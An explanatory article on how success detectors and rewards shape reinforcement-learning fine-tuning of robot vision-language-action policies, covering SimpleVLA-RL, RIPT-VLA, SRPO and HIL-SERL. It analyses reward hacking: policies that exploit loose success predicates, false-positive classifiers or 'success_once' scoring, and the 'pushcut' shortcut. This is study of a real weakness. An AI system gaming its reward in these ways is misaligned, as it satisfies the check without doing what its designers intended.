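# Success Detectors and Rewards in Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Policies

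## VLA policies, rewards and success labels

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements of the arm and gripper. Engineers train these networks mainly by imitation learning, in which people steer a robot through a task many times and the network learns to reproduce their movements. Reinforcement learning can follow as a second stage. The robot attempts the task on its own, and the training algorithm uses a score for each attempt to adjust the network.

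The second stage, unlike imitation, needs a procedure for determining whether the robot did the task. Any such procedure is a success detector, and its output for one attempt, usually a single bit, is a success label. The detector may be a few lines of simulator code, a classifier trained on labelled images, or a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images or video together with text and outputs text.

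### Training by imitation

Nearly all leading VLA policies build on a VLM, according to the survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Engineers take a VLM already trained on images and text from the internet and adapt it to output robot commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes the usual inputs and outputs. An observation consists of images from several cameras and the current positions of the robot's joints. The policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, and the robot often carries out only the first part of it before the policy computes another.

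*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a simple version of the recipe. The training data are 970,000 recorded demonstrations from many different robots. Each command has seven dimensions, and the developers divided the range of each dimension into 256 bins, so that a movement becomes a string of seven tokens. Given an image and an instruction, the network assigns a probability to every bin. The loss is the usual one for language models, and it is smaller when the network gives a higher probability to the bin containing the demonstrator's movement. If that probability is the same, the loss is the same, whether the arm is moving through free space or the gripper should be closing on the bowl.

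Newer policies often output continuous movements instead of bins, but the objective has the same shape. Ai and colleagues write it as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-T:t},\, \mathcal{C}_t)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of demonstrations, $a_{t:t+H}$ for the next chunk of actions, $o_{t-T:t}$ for the recent observations and $\mathcal{C}_t$ for the prompt, which normally holds just the instruction. Training adjusts the weights to make the demonstrators' actions as probable as possible, given the robot's camera images and joint readings at the time. The formula has no term for whether the bowl is on the plate. Success is judged instead by the people who operated the robot and by whoever discarded the bad recordings.

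A program can also select the demonstrations used for training. MimicGen, which turns a few human demonstrations into thousands of simulated ones, keeps only the trials that pass the simulator's success check. The check determines which recordings are in the training data, but the loss still compares the policy's actions with the recorded ones. π0.7's training data also include failures and clumsy attempts, so annotators gave episodes a quality score from 1 to 5 and marked the segments in which the robot made a mistake. These human judgments of success enter training as part of the prompt rather than as a reward. At run time, the operator can prompt for high quality and no mistakes.

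### What the imitation objective leaves open

A policy that finds the object named in the instruction and moves accordingly can score as well on this objective as one that uses the instruction to look up a familiar movement. If every demonstration of "put the bowl on the plate" follows roughly the same path, both policies produce the same actions on the training data and therefore have the same loss.

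Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, looked for the lookup pattern in π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, after fine-tuning it on simulated tasks and then changing the instruction or the scene. When told to put a plate on the cabinet, the policy could carry out the bowl placement it knew from its demonstrations, with a clean grasp. Of 381 trials with these changes, 69% followed the original task, another demonstrated task or a mixture of the two, 27% carried out the changed task or came close, and 4% produced no coherent movement. The 69% is, if anything, too low, because two of the changes left the familiar movement more or less valid. Without those two, the share is 87% of 291 trials. These figures rest on human judgments of video, though a second annotator who labelled 117 of the trials agreed reasonably well (a kappa of 0.78, where 1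 is perfect agreement). *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which a model told to pick up the salad dressing grasped the tin of alphabet soup that had replaced it.

Chen and colleagues improved such policies without using a reward. They added demonstrations in which the same instruction calls for different movements in visibly different scenes, and trained on them in matched pairs. Success in simulated scenes with swapped object positions rose from 36% to 59%, and success on a real arm at unseen positions rose from 3 in 40 to 35 in 40. A success detector that ran only on the original scenes would not have exposed the problem, because a policy that responds to the scene and one that repeats a familiar movement both put the bowl on the plate there. The detector can distinguish them only if the robot also practises in scenes where the familiar movement fails.

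### Why designers add reinforcement learning

The usual case for reinforcement learning rests on two other weaknesses of imitation. The first is that errors compound. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left of anything in the demonstrations, the policy must make its next prediction from an unfamiliar view. That prediction is likely to be a little worse, so the robot drifts further. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that, for a family of control problems, a smooth policy without elaborate randomness makes larger errors in execution than on the expert's own data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself.

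It is less clear how much of this applies to modern VLA policies. The same paper shows that more complex policies can escape its lower bound, and in its simulations action chunks and diffusion models (networks that generate an action by gradually removing noise) kept the error down. Many VLA policies already combine action chunks with diffusion or a closely related method. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. However, the proof covers every algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings, including reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset. A policy gets past this limit through fresh experience of the states that its own mistakes lead to, which can come from the robot practising with reinforcement learning or from a human stepping in to correct it.

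The other weakness of imitation is that a policy can at best perform as well as its demonstrations, as Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π\*0.6*. Teleoperation is slow and awkward, but the imitation objective treats a quicker way of placing the bowl than any operator used as an error, whereas a reward for finishing, or for finishing soon, would treat it as an improvement. Changing the demonstration data can raise this limit. π0.7 learns partly from recordings of robots trained with reinforcement learning, and Ai and colleagues report that it matches much more specialised policies trained that way on tasks such as operating an espresso machine.

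### Rollouts, returns and advantages

"Put the bowl on the plate" is a convenient example because it is a benchmark task. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) includes it among the Goal tasks it takes from LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated manipulation tasks.

One attempt at the task, from start to end, is a rollout. Formally it is a sequence of observations and actions, $\tau = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_T)$. At each step the robot receives a reward $r_t$, which is just a number. The plainest scheme gives 0 at every step and 1 at the end if the success detector accepts the rollout. A progress reward would instead rise along the way, for instance as the bowl gets nearer to the plate. The return is the sum of the rewards:

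$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t$$

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return. Many versions give less weight to later rewards, but Amin and colleagues, whose notation this is, do not. Under the plain scheme, the return is the success label itself, so the average return is the share of rollouts that the detector accepts. Training pushes up this share, which matches the share of rollouts that end with the bowl on the plate only as far as the detector is right.

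A single bit at the end of several hundred movements gives little guidance on which movements mattered. The value function helps with this. It is a network that predicts, from the current observation, the total reward still to come:

$$V^{\pi}(o_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}\Big]$$

In the bowl task this is the probability that the detector will accept the rollout, judging from how things look now. The advantage of an action measures how much better things turned out than the value function predicted. In its n-step form, which looks $N$ steps ahead, it is

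$$A^{\pi}(o_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V^{\pi}(o_{t+N})\Big] - V^{\pi}(o_t)$$

Suppose the value is 0.6 when the gripper hovers over the bowl and 0.9 ten steps later, when the robot holds the bowl firmly. With no reward in between, the advantage is 0 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the robot had tipped the bowl over and the value had dropped to 0.2, the advantage would be −0.4. With a small $N$, the result depends heavily on the value function's predictions. If $N$ reaches the end of the rollout, the advantage is the success label minus the initial prediction. This doesn't rely on later value predictions, but it is noisier because it includes the effects of everything that happened later.

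The last step is to change the policy. The classic way is the policy gradient, which moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} A^{\pi}(o_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\Big]$$

where $J$ is the average return. The logarithm is the same one as in the imitation objective. Imitation raises the probability of every action in the data by the same rule. The policy gradient takes actions from the robot's own rollouts and multiplies each by its advantage, so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. Some VLA policies cannot easily supply the probability of an action, which this formula requires. Recap, the method that Amin and colleagues introduce, avoids the difficulty by tagging actions as better or worse and training on all of them.

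If a policy never gets the bowl onto the plate, every label is 0, no action looks better than any other, and the gradient vanishes. Reinforcement learning with success labels is therefore nearly always used to fine-tune a VLA policy that has first been trained by imitation until some of its rollouts succeed. Designers often subtract a penalty for straying far from a reference policy, typically the one that collected the data.

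### Four questions about a success detector

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and sorts them by the source of the judgment: a person, a rule, a separately trained network, or the policy's own internal signals. Detectors also differ in who sets the criterion for success. A programmer may write a success predicate, which is code that tests the simulator's state, such as whether the bowl is on the plate. An operator may label rollouts by hand. A reward model is a trained network whose score serves as the reward. Its criterion comes from whoever labelled its training data, though the criterion may have shifted somewhat during training.

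A predicate needs the exact position of the bowl, which a physics engine can provide but which can only be estimated with a camera, so Wan and colleagues describe such predicates as confined to simulation. A detector on a real robot usually works from images, in which a bowl just behind the plate can look much like one on it.

The timing of the success check can affect both which episodes count as successes and what the policy learns. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) describes LIBERO as checking after every control step and ending the episode as a success as soon as the goal condition holds. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) reports success rates under a rule called "success_once", which counts an episode if it reaches the success state at any point. Suppose the robot sets the bowl on the plate and then sweeps it off while withdrawing its arm. This episode is a success under "success_once" but a failure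 if only the final scene is checked. If the episode stops at the first success, it ends before the arm withdraws, so training gives the policy no reason to withdraw it carefully.

Finally, methods differ in how they use the success detector's output to update the policy. The output can serve directly as the reward in a policy gradient. It can also train a value function, which supplies the advantages for the policy update, or determine which rollouts are added to the training set for another round of imitation learning. The same detector error harms the policy differently in each case.

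### When the detector is wrong

A detector makes a false positive error when it accepts a failed rollout and a false negative error when it rejects a successful one. Precision is the share of accepted rollouts that succeeded. Recall is the share of successful rollouts that the detector accepts.

Consider a weak policy that gets the bowl onto the plate in 5% of its attempts, and a detector that accepts 90% of successes and only 5% of failures. Over 2,000 rollouts the counts are:

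| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on the plate | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Bowl elsewhere | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is 90/185, or about 49%. More than half of the rollouts the detector labels successes are failures, because failures far outnumber successes. This problem isn't visible in overall accuracy. The detector classifies 94.75% of rollouts correctly, and one that rejected everything would classify 95% correctly. This is a good reason to report false positives and false negatives separately, as Wan and colleagues advise.

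The picture improves as the policy does. With $p$ for the policy's success rate, precision is

$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

and at a success rate of 50% it reaches about 95%. The detector is least trustworthy at the start of training, when the policy most needs correction. This assumes that the two error rates stay put while the policy changes, which is a large assumption.

If the accepted rollouts serve as new demonstrations, a precision of 49% means that about half of what the policy imitates is failure. A policy gradient is less affected if the false positives are spread randomly among the failures. A success then receives an average reward of 0.9 and a failure 0.05, so the updates still favour success, though they are quite noisy. False positives are more harmful when they cluster. If the detector always accepts a bowl resting on the table just behind the plate's rim, for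 example, that failure receives a reward of 1, more than the average for a real success, and the policy gradient will favour it.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward without doing what its designers intended. A robot that learned to put the bowl behind the rim would be an example, and its measured success rate would rise as it learned.

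## SimpleVLA-RL: a simulator's success check as the only reward

A success predicate reads object positions directly from the simulator, so its main weakness is the choice of conditions. The programmer may have left out a condition that a person giving the instruction would take for granted.

### The goal condition of a LIBERO task

Each LIBERO task comes with a text file that lists the objects, the regions where they may start, the instruction and the goal. For "put the bowl on the plate", the goal in LIBERO's public code is a single line:

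`(And (On akita_black_bowl_1 plate_1))`

The two long names identify one bowl and one plate. `On` refers to a function that reads their positions from the physics engine. It returns true when the two objects touch, the bowl's reference point is at least as high as the plate's, and the two points are less than 3 cm apart horizontally. `And` requires every relation after it to hold at the same time. The bowl task has only one relation, but "put the yellow and white mug in the microwave and close it" needs two, one checking that the mug is inside and the other that the door is shut.

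The bowl's goal has no condition on the gripper, so the robot succeeds as soon as the bowl it is lowering touches the middle of the plate. LIBERO ends the episode at the first success, so the robot never has to let go. The goal also doesn't check which way up the bowl is or whether the arm knocked over the wine bottle on the way.

A designer can add conditions to a goal, but has to think of each one first. For example, metafine, a different robotics project, has a small language for writing such goals called *Predicate DSL*. It includes a test for whether the gripper has closed on an object and a "not" operator, so a goal can require that the bowl rests on the plate and that the gripper is not holding it.

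### From eight success labels to an update

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a VLA policy with a predicate of this kind as the only reward. It starts from OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA that outputs action chunks, and first trains it by imitation. The standard OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous movements, but this version outputs tokens because computing the policy gradient requires the probability of each action.

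Then, in each cycle of reinforcement learning, the simulator sets up a scene and the policy attempts the task eight times from the same starting state. The attempts differ because the policy samples its action tokens at random. Li and colleagues use a sampling temperature of 1.6 instead of 1, which flattens the token probabilities so that the robot tries unlikely movements more often. Each rollout ends with a reward of 1 when the predicate holds, or 0 when the time limit runs out (512 steps in LIBERO).

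Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that other researchers developed for language models, converts these eight bits into advantages. It has no value function. Instead it compares each rollout's reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_8)}$$

Suppose two of the eight rollouts put the bowl on the plate. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (Software that computes the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The same calculation for other groups shows that a success counts for most when it is rare:

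| Successes among 8 rollouts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Every action in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. If the robot grasps the bowl cleanly and then drops it beside the plate, the update makes both the grasp and the drop less probable. Updates from successful rollouts, which also contain clean grasps, correct this only over many groups.

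The update itself maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{1}{|a_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

where $|a_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of an action under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that collected the rollout. The clipping limits how far one round of updates can go. For an action in a successful rollout, the objective stops rising once $\rho$ reaches 1.28, so there is nothing to gain from pushing a probability of 0.10 above 0.128. The usual upper limit is 1.2, and Li and colleagues raised it so that rare movements could become common more quickly. They also dropped the customary penalty for straying from a reference policy. Once imitation is over, no term in the objective favours the demonstrators' way of doing the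 task.

If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, each reward equals the mean, so the policy learns nothing from comparing them. Li and colleagues discard these groups and keep sampling until the batch contains only groups with both successes and failures. They report that this filter, the raised clipping limit and the higher temperature each brought an improvement of 10 to 15% on LIBERO-Long, the suite with the longest tasks.

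A single false positive can keep a group in the batch that the filter would otherwise drop. Suppose that none of the eight rollouts does the task, but one happens to satisfy the predicate. The group stays in the batch, and the false positive is the only rollout with a positive advantage, at +2.65.

### What the success check bought

LIBERO's four main suites have ten tasks each, with 50 demonstrations per task. RoboTwin is a pair of simulated benchmarks for two-armed robots, and its second version also varies the clutter, lighting, background and table height. The table below gives average success rates from Li and colleagues, including those of the best competing policy in each comparison. UniVLA, DP3, π0 and RDT learned only by imitation.

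| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 50 demonstrations per task | 91.0% | 99.1% | 95.2% (UniVLA) |
| LIBERO, 1 demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% | – |
| RoboTwin 1.0, 4 tasks | 39.8% | 70.4% | 58.1% (DP3) |
| RoboTwin 2.0, 12 tasks | 38.3% | 68.8% | 49.2% (π0) |
| Two real arms, 4 tasks | 17.5% | 38.5% | 23.5% (RDT) |

Most strikingly, a policy that imitated one demonstration per task and then practiced with the simulator's success check as its reward did better than one that only imitated all 50 demonstrations. On LIBERO-Long, practice raised the first policy's success rate from 17.3% to 91.7%. For LIBERO overall, the conference version of *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports reaching 99% of state-of-the-art performance, slightly less than the earlier version, which claimed the state of the art.

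In simulation, the policy is tested on new scenes but scored by the same kind of success check that supplied its reward. If it had learned to touch the plate with the bowl and never let go, those episodes would still count towards its 99.1%.

The real-robot trials are a better check on this, because there is no simulator state to consult. Li and colleagues trained entirely in simulation, then ran 50 trials per task on two physical arms, against backgrounds the policy had not seen. Success rates rose from 38% to 70% for stacking bowls, from 30% to 60% for clicking a bell, from 0% to 14% for picking up a bottle, and from 2% to 10% for placing an empty cup. (These figures are from the paper's results table, which differs from its text on one of the four tasks and some of the numbers.) The improvement therefore carries over to real robots, but success rates of 10% and 14% are far below the simulated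 ones.

Reinforcement learning also seemed to do less harm to the policy's performance on other tasks. Li and colleagues trained on nine of a suite's ten tasks and held out the tenth, comparing reinforcement learning on the simulator's success check with further imitation learning. Both methods exceeded 90% success on the nine training tasks. On the held-out task, further imitation learning usually lowered the success rate, often to 0%, while reinforcement learning raised it, in one case from 43.3% to 71.8%.

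Reinforcement learning with this reward works only if the policy already succeeds sometimes. On five RoboTwin tasks, a policy with no task-specific demonstrations had a success rate of 0% both before and after reinforcement learning. With 100 demonstrations per task, the average rose from 7.3% to 25.4%, and with 1,000 it rose from 28.2% to 50.4%. The group filter explains why, since it keeps only groups that contain both successes and failures. One policy started with a 1.2% success rate at picking up two bottles. At that rate, only about 9% of groups of eight attempts contain any success, and the policy improved only to 4.3%. At a success rate of 28.2%, about 93% of groups are mixed and therefore usable.

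### RIPT-VLA: nearly the same recipe

*Interactive Post-Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar method, RIPT-VLA, a few months before SimpleVLA-RL. Both methods use groups of rollouts, binary success labels and no value function, and both discard groups in which every rollout has the same outcome. RIPT-VLA computes a rollout's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the *other* rollouts in the group, without dividing by the standard deviation. With two successes in eight rollouts, each success gets an advantage of $1 - 1/7 \approx +0.86$ and each failure gets $0 - 2/7 \approx -0.29$. The ratio between these advantages is the same as in GRPO, but GRPO gives extra weight to groups with mostly successes or mostly failures.

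Tan and colleagues also include policies that output continuous movements. They add a small network that predicts a spread around each movement, which turns the single output into a probability distribution.

The gains depend on how good the policy already was. OpenVLA-OFT went from 96.7% to 97.5% on LIBERO, while QueST, a much smaller 20-million-parameter policy, went from 82.7% to 93.6%. In a separate test, QueST learned a task from 50 demonstrations in one scene and then saw one demonstration of the same task in a different scene. Imitation alone gave a success rate of around 5% in the new scene. In the best of five such scene pairs, reinforcement learning raised the rate from 3.5% to 97.2%. Changing the goal was harder than changing the scene. With three demonstrations of a new goal, such as putting the mug on the left plate instead of the right one, reinforcement learning raised the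 average success rate from 0.7% to 59.7%.

Li and colleagues got results similar to those of Tan and colleagues with a different policy and a somewhat different advantage formula, so the exact choice of advantage probably matters less than having a reliable success check and a policy that sometimes passes it. Tan and colleagues chose the binary reward partly because, they argue, a learned reward model easily leads to reward hacking, especially when there are few rollouts to train it on.

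### Pushcut

In one RoboTwin 2.0 task, the robot has to move a can beside a pot. In every demonstration, the arm grasps the can, carries it over and sets it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", for a push-driven shortcut. They also saw it in tasks where the robot has to place one object to the left or right of another. They show images of it but don't report how often the trained policy pushes.

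This is unsurprising, because a push and a grasp that both satisfy the predicate earn the same reward of 1. If the arm nudges the can into place in one of eight randomly sampled rollouts and the other seven fail, the successful rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. Pushing also skips the grasp, which is often the hardest part, so it may succeed more often. The division by rollout length in the GRPO objective also favors pushing, because it gives each action in a short successful rollout more weight than each action in a long one.

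Li and colleagues treat pushcut as a discovery and compare it to the "aha moment" that researchers reported when a language model, DeepSeek-R1, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. That is a fair reading when the instruction is to move a can next to a pot, because most people would not mind how the can got there if it was closed and the table was clear. *RLinf-VLA* reports an even clearer example. A policy trained only by imitation had picked up the human operators' habit of rotating the gripper before closing a drawer. After reinforcement learning in simulation, the policy just pushed the drawer shut. On a real robot, each version succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, but the one trained with reinforcement learning was faster.

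The same push would be an exploit if it left the scene in a state that the person wanted to avoid but the success check did not test for. The can might fall over and lie beside the pot, the arm might shove the pot towards the can, or an open can might spill, which a simulator without liquids cannot represent. Li and colleagues do not say which conditions the success check for this task contains, so it is unclear which of these outcomes would have earned a reward.

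A developer could check with little effort whether the pushes are good solutions. The developer could record the simulator's full state at the end of each rollout and run a stricter predicate over the recordings, one that also requires the can to stand upright, the pot to be where it started and the gripper to have moved clear. Pushes that still pass are good solutions by any reasonable standard. The developer could then change the scene by using a heavier can, a rougher table or an obstacle in the path. A policy that pushes because the simulated table is unrealistically slippery would fail in these scenes, although the fault would lie in the simulator's physics rather than the predicate. The real-robot trials do not help answer the question because they included neither the can task nor the left-and-right placing tasks.

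Pushcut shows that a policy will abandon the demonstrated route when a different one earns the same reward, but it does not prove reward hacking. Demonstrations contain much unstated information about how to do a task, such as lifting objects over obstacles and putting them down gently. After enough reinforcement learning, a policy keeps these habits only if they help it satisfy the predicate.

### Reaching the goal and then losing it

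The "success_once" rule in *RLinf-VLA* defines both the training objective and the reported score. For example, in a 512-step episode, a rollout would still earn a reward of 1 if the arm placed the bowl on the plate at step 180 and swept it off at step 200.

With GRPO, the framework can also apply a "valid action mask", which excludes every step after the first success from the update. In the example, the first 180 steps get a positive advantage and the remaining 332 have no effect on the weights, so the sweep at step 200 is neither rewarded nor punished. The policy's behavior after success comes from its imitation training, but it can drift because the updates from the first 180 steps change weights that the later steps also use.

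The mask makes sense for this objective because steps after the first success cannot change the reward. It improved results on LIBERO-Goal but made no clear difference on ManiSkill, another simulated benchmark. With PPO, which uses a value function, the framework can reset each simulated scene as soon as the robot succeeds, and doing so also raised the success rate for a given amount of training. With GRPO, a single policy's success rate across 130 LIBERO tasks rose from 42.09% to 98.11%.

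If the bowl has to stay on the plate, the designer could evaluate the predicate only at the end of the episode, or require it to hold for, say, 50 steps in a row with the gripper open. The rollout in the example would then earn 0. But a weak policy satisfies a stricter rule less often, so more groups contain only failures and drop out of the batch. Designers may be tempted to leave the predicate loose partly because a loose predicate is easier to learn from.

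### Adding reward for partial success

With a binary reward, a rollout that carries the bowl to the edge of the plate and drops it scores the same as one that never touches the bowl. To reward the first rollout more, designers have to specify what counts as progress.

*STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) divides a pick-and-place task by hand into four stages, Reach, Grasp, Transport and Place, and uses thresholds on the simulator's state to decide when each stage ends. Reach ends when the gripper touches the object, Grasp when the object has risen above a small height, and Transport when the object is within a set distance of the goal. The task succeeds when the robot has released the object and the object remains stable in the goal region, which is a stricter condition than LIBERO's `On`.

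Within a stage, the policy earns reward for progress. During Reach, the state has a score of

$$\Phi(s_t) = \sigma\!\left(1 - \frac{\lVert x_{\text{gripper}} - x_{\text{object}}\rVert}{d}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $d$ is a length that sets the scale. At a distance of $d$ the score is 0.5, and at contact it is about 0.73. The policy receives the change in this score from step to step on top of the final success reward, a technique called potential-based shaping. Xu and colleagues also use the stages to compare recorded rollouts. They pair a better and a worse execution of the same stage, but only if the stage before it was successful, and train the policy to prefer the better one. With imitation, preferences and shaped rewards combined, they report success rates of 98.0% on SimplerEnv and 96.4% on ManiSkill3,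 both simulated benchmarks.

The stages reward a particular method as well as the result. A policy that pushes a can to its destination never lifts it above the height threshold, so it never completes Grasp and gets no reward for Transport. That is desirable if the can needs to be lifted, for example to prevent spills, because the stages then encode a real requirement that the predicate lacked. But if lifting was just the obvious way to do the task, the stages discourage a better solution. Li and colleagues argue that their binary reward avoids this problem by leaving the policy free to find unexpected methods. The stages also require someone to choose stages, thresholds and distances for each kind of task.

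*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids hand-written stages by comparing failed rollouts with the policy's own successes. The predicate first sorts the rollouts in a batch into successes and failures. V-JEPA 2, an existing network trained on large amounts of video, then converts the video of each rollout into a list of numbers. SRPO clusters the successful rollouts, so that different ways of doing the task stay separate, and measures how far each failed rollout is from the nearest cluster centre. A success gets a reward of 1. A failure gets between 0 and 0.8, with higher rewards for shorter distances and 0.4 at the average distance.

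These rewards go into the same GRPO formula, but they can give a failed rollout a positive advantage, which a binary reward cannot. For example, in a group with two successes at reward 1 and six failures at 0.68, 0.48, 0.40, 0.40, 0.32 and 0.12, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.30. The successes have an advantage of about +1.5, and the worst failure has about −1.4. The best failure has an advantage of about +0.4, so the update makes its actions more probable.

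Fei and colleagues tested this on LIBERO, starting with a policy that had seen one demonstration per task and had the same 48.9% success rate as the one-demonstration policy of Li and colleagues. Their policy reached 99.2%, against 96.9% with the binary reward, and the gap was widest on LIBERO-Long (98.6% against 91.7%). They tried maximum rewards for failures of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and found that 0.8 worked best, with 1.0 second and 0 last. When they replaced the policy's own successes with 50 fixed expert rollouts per task, training took about 1.4 times as long and ended at a lower success rate. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as camera position, lighting and layout, the overall success rate rose from 19.4% to 59.6%, but it reached only 17.1% with a moved camera.

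SRPO also rewards failed attempts for resembling the attempts that have satisfied the predicate so far. This needs no extra labels, but it can spread the predicate's mistakes. If the first few successes in the can task are pushes, a failed push will probably earn more than a failed grasp, because its video looks more like the reference. If one of the "successes" is a false positive, failures that resemble it also earn partial credit. With a binary reward, a false positive reinforces only its own actions. Fei and colleagues did not test for this, and LIBERO would be a poor place to look for it, because success rates there are close to 100% as measured by the predicate.

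### Why predicates rarely work on a real robot

Outside a simulator, somebody has to measure every quantity in a predicate. This is easy for a few tasks, such as closing a drawer, which slides along one track, so a single sensor can detect whether it is shut. The bowl task is harder because it involves two loose objects, and the robot has to locate both from camera images while its arm blocks part of the view.

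Small measurement errors matter here because the tolerances are small. Suppose the cameras estimate the distance between bowl and plate with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A bowl that is really 2.5 cm off centre always passes the 3 cm test in simulation, but would fail it about 31% of the time on the real table. Contact is even harder to detect, since a bowl held two millimetres above the plate looks much like one resting on it. Some simulated goals depend on quantities that an ordinary camera cannot measure. The simulator OmniGibson, for example, tracks temperature over time as an internal variable, according to its *object states* documentation.

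The training method also relies on the simulator to reset scenes. GRPO compares rollouts from the same starting state, which a simulator can restore exactly but a person can restore only roughly. This imprecision is a minor problem. When Tan and colleagues randomly shifted the objects' starting positions, performance held steady for shifts of around 2.5 cm and began to fall only beyond about 5 cm. The number of resets is a much bigger obstacle. Fei and colleagues use 64 starting scenes with eight rollouts each, or 512 rollouts per update. At half a minute per attempt, including the reset, one robot would need more than four hours for a single update, and the quickest of their four LIBERO suites took 59 updates.

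Researchers have therefore kept this kind of practice in simulation. Li and colleagues moved the finished policy to real arms. RLinf-VLA did the same, but also had to match the real camera position to the simulated one. Fei and colleagues avoided trial and error in their real-robot experiments, citing safety and the time that manual resets take. They trained on recorded demonstrations and used video similarity to decide which steps made progress, which requires no access to object positions. A real robot needs a success detector that works from camera images to practise, and for a single task, a classifier trained on a modest number of labelled images can be enough.

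## HIL-SERL and ConRFT: a success classifier trained for one task

HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, gets its reward from a success classifier trained on a few minutes of human input. A person steers the robot through a task and presses a button when the task is done. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used this system to train small networks from scratch, one for each task. These networks are not VLA policies, but ConRFT later applied the same kind of reward to one.

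### Five minutes of labelled images

In one HIL-SERL task, the robot pushes a memory card into its slot on a computer's motherboard. An operator first does this by remote control with a SpaceMouse (a knob that moves in all directions) and presses its button when the card is in. Images recorded at that point get the label 1 and all others get 0. Luo and colleagues typically collect 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples per task from about ten attempts of ten seconds each, which takes around five minutes.

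The classifier puts two layers on top of a ResNet-10, a small image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. After 100 training iterations on the labelled images, it can detect from the current camera images whether the robot has succeeded.

The operator may define success with conditions that a simple predicate would miss. For a USB connector, success means the plug is fully in the socket and the gripper has let go, whereas LIBERO's bowl goal has no condition on the gripper. For the memory card, success means full insertion without closing the latch, because an unlatched card is easier to pull out for the next attempt. The classifier must detect these differences in images, so the choice of camera matters. The USB policy uses two wrist cameras and a side camera, but its classifier uses only the side camera.

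The HIL-SERL paper reports classifier accuracies of 95% to 99%, depending on the task. With five negatives for every positive, a classifier that rejected everything would score 83%. Accuracy is also measured per time step, and a ten-second rollout at ten steps per second has 100 of them. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of the steps in failed rollouts, independently of each other, about 63% of those rollouts would contain at least one false positive. The real share would be lower, because successive images look alike and errors therefore cluster. Still, accuracy per step is a poor guide to accuracy per rollout, and the paper does not report false positives and false negatives separately.

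### From the classifier to the policy

The robot receives a positive reward when the classifier accepts the current state, and otherwise nothing, apart from a small penalty for needless gripper movements in some tasks. HIL-SERL passes this reward to the policy through a Q-function, a network that predicts the total future reward from an observation *and* an action. Training moves each prediction towards

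$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next observation, $a'$ the policy's next action and $\gamma$ a discount factor, 0.97 for the memory card. If success is worth 1, an action 30 steps before it is worth about 0.40, and an action 60 steps before it about 0.16. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to choose actions with high predicted values, which favours finishing quickly.

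A false positive raises the values of earlier actions in the same way. If the classifier accepts a card lying crookedly on top of the slot, the action that put it there gets a value near 1, the action before it gets 0.97, and so on towards the start of the rollout.

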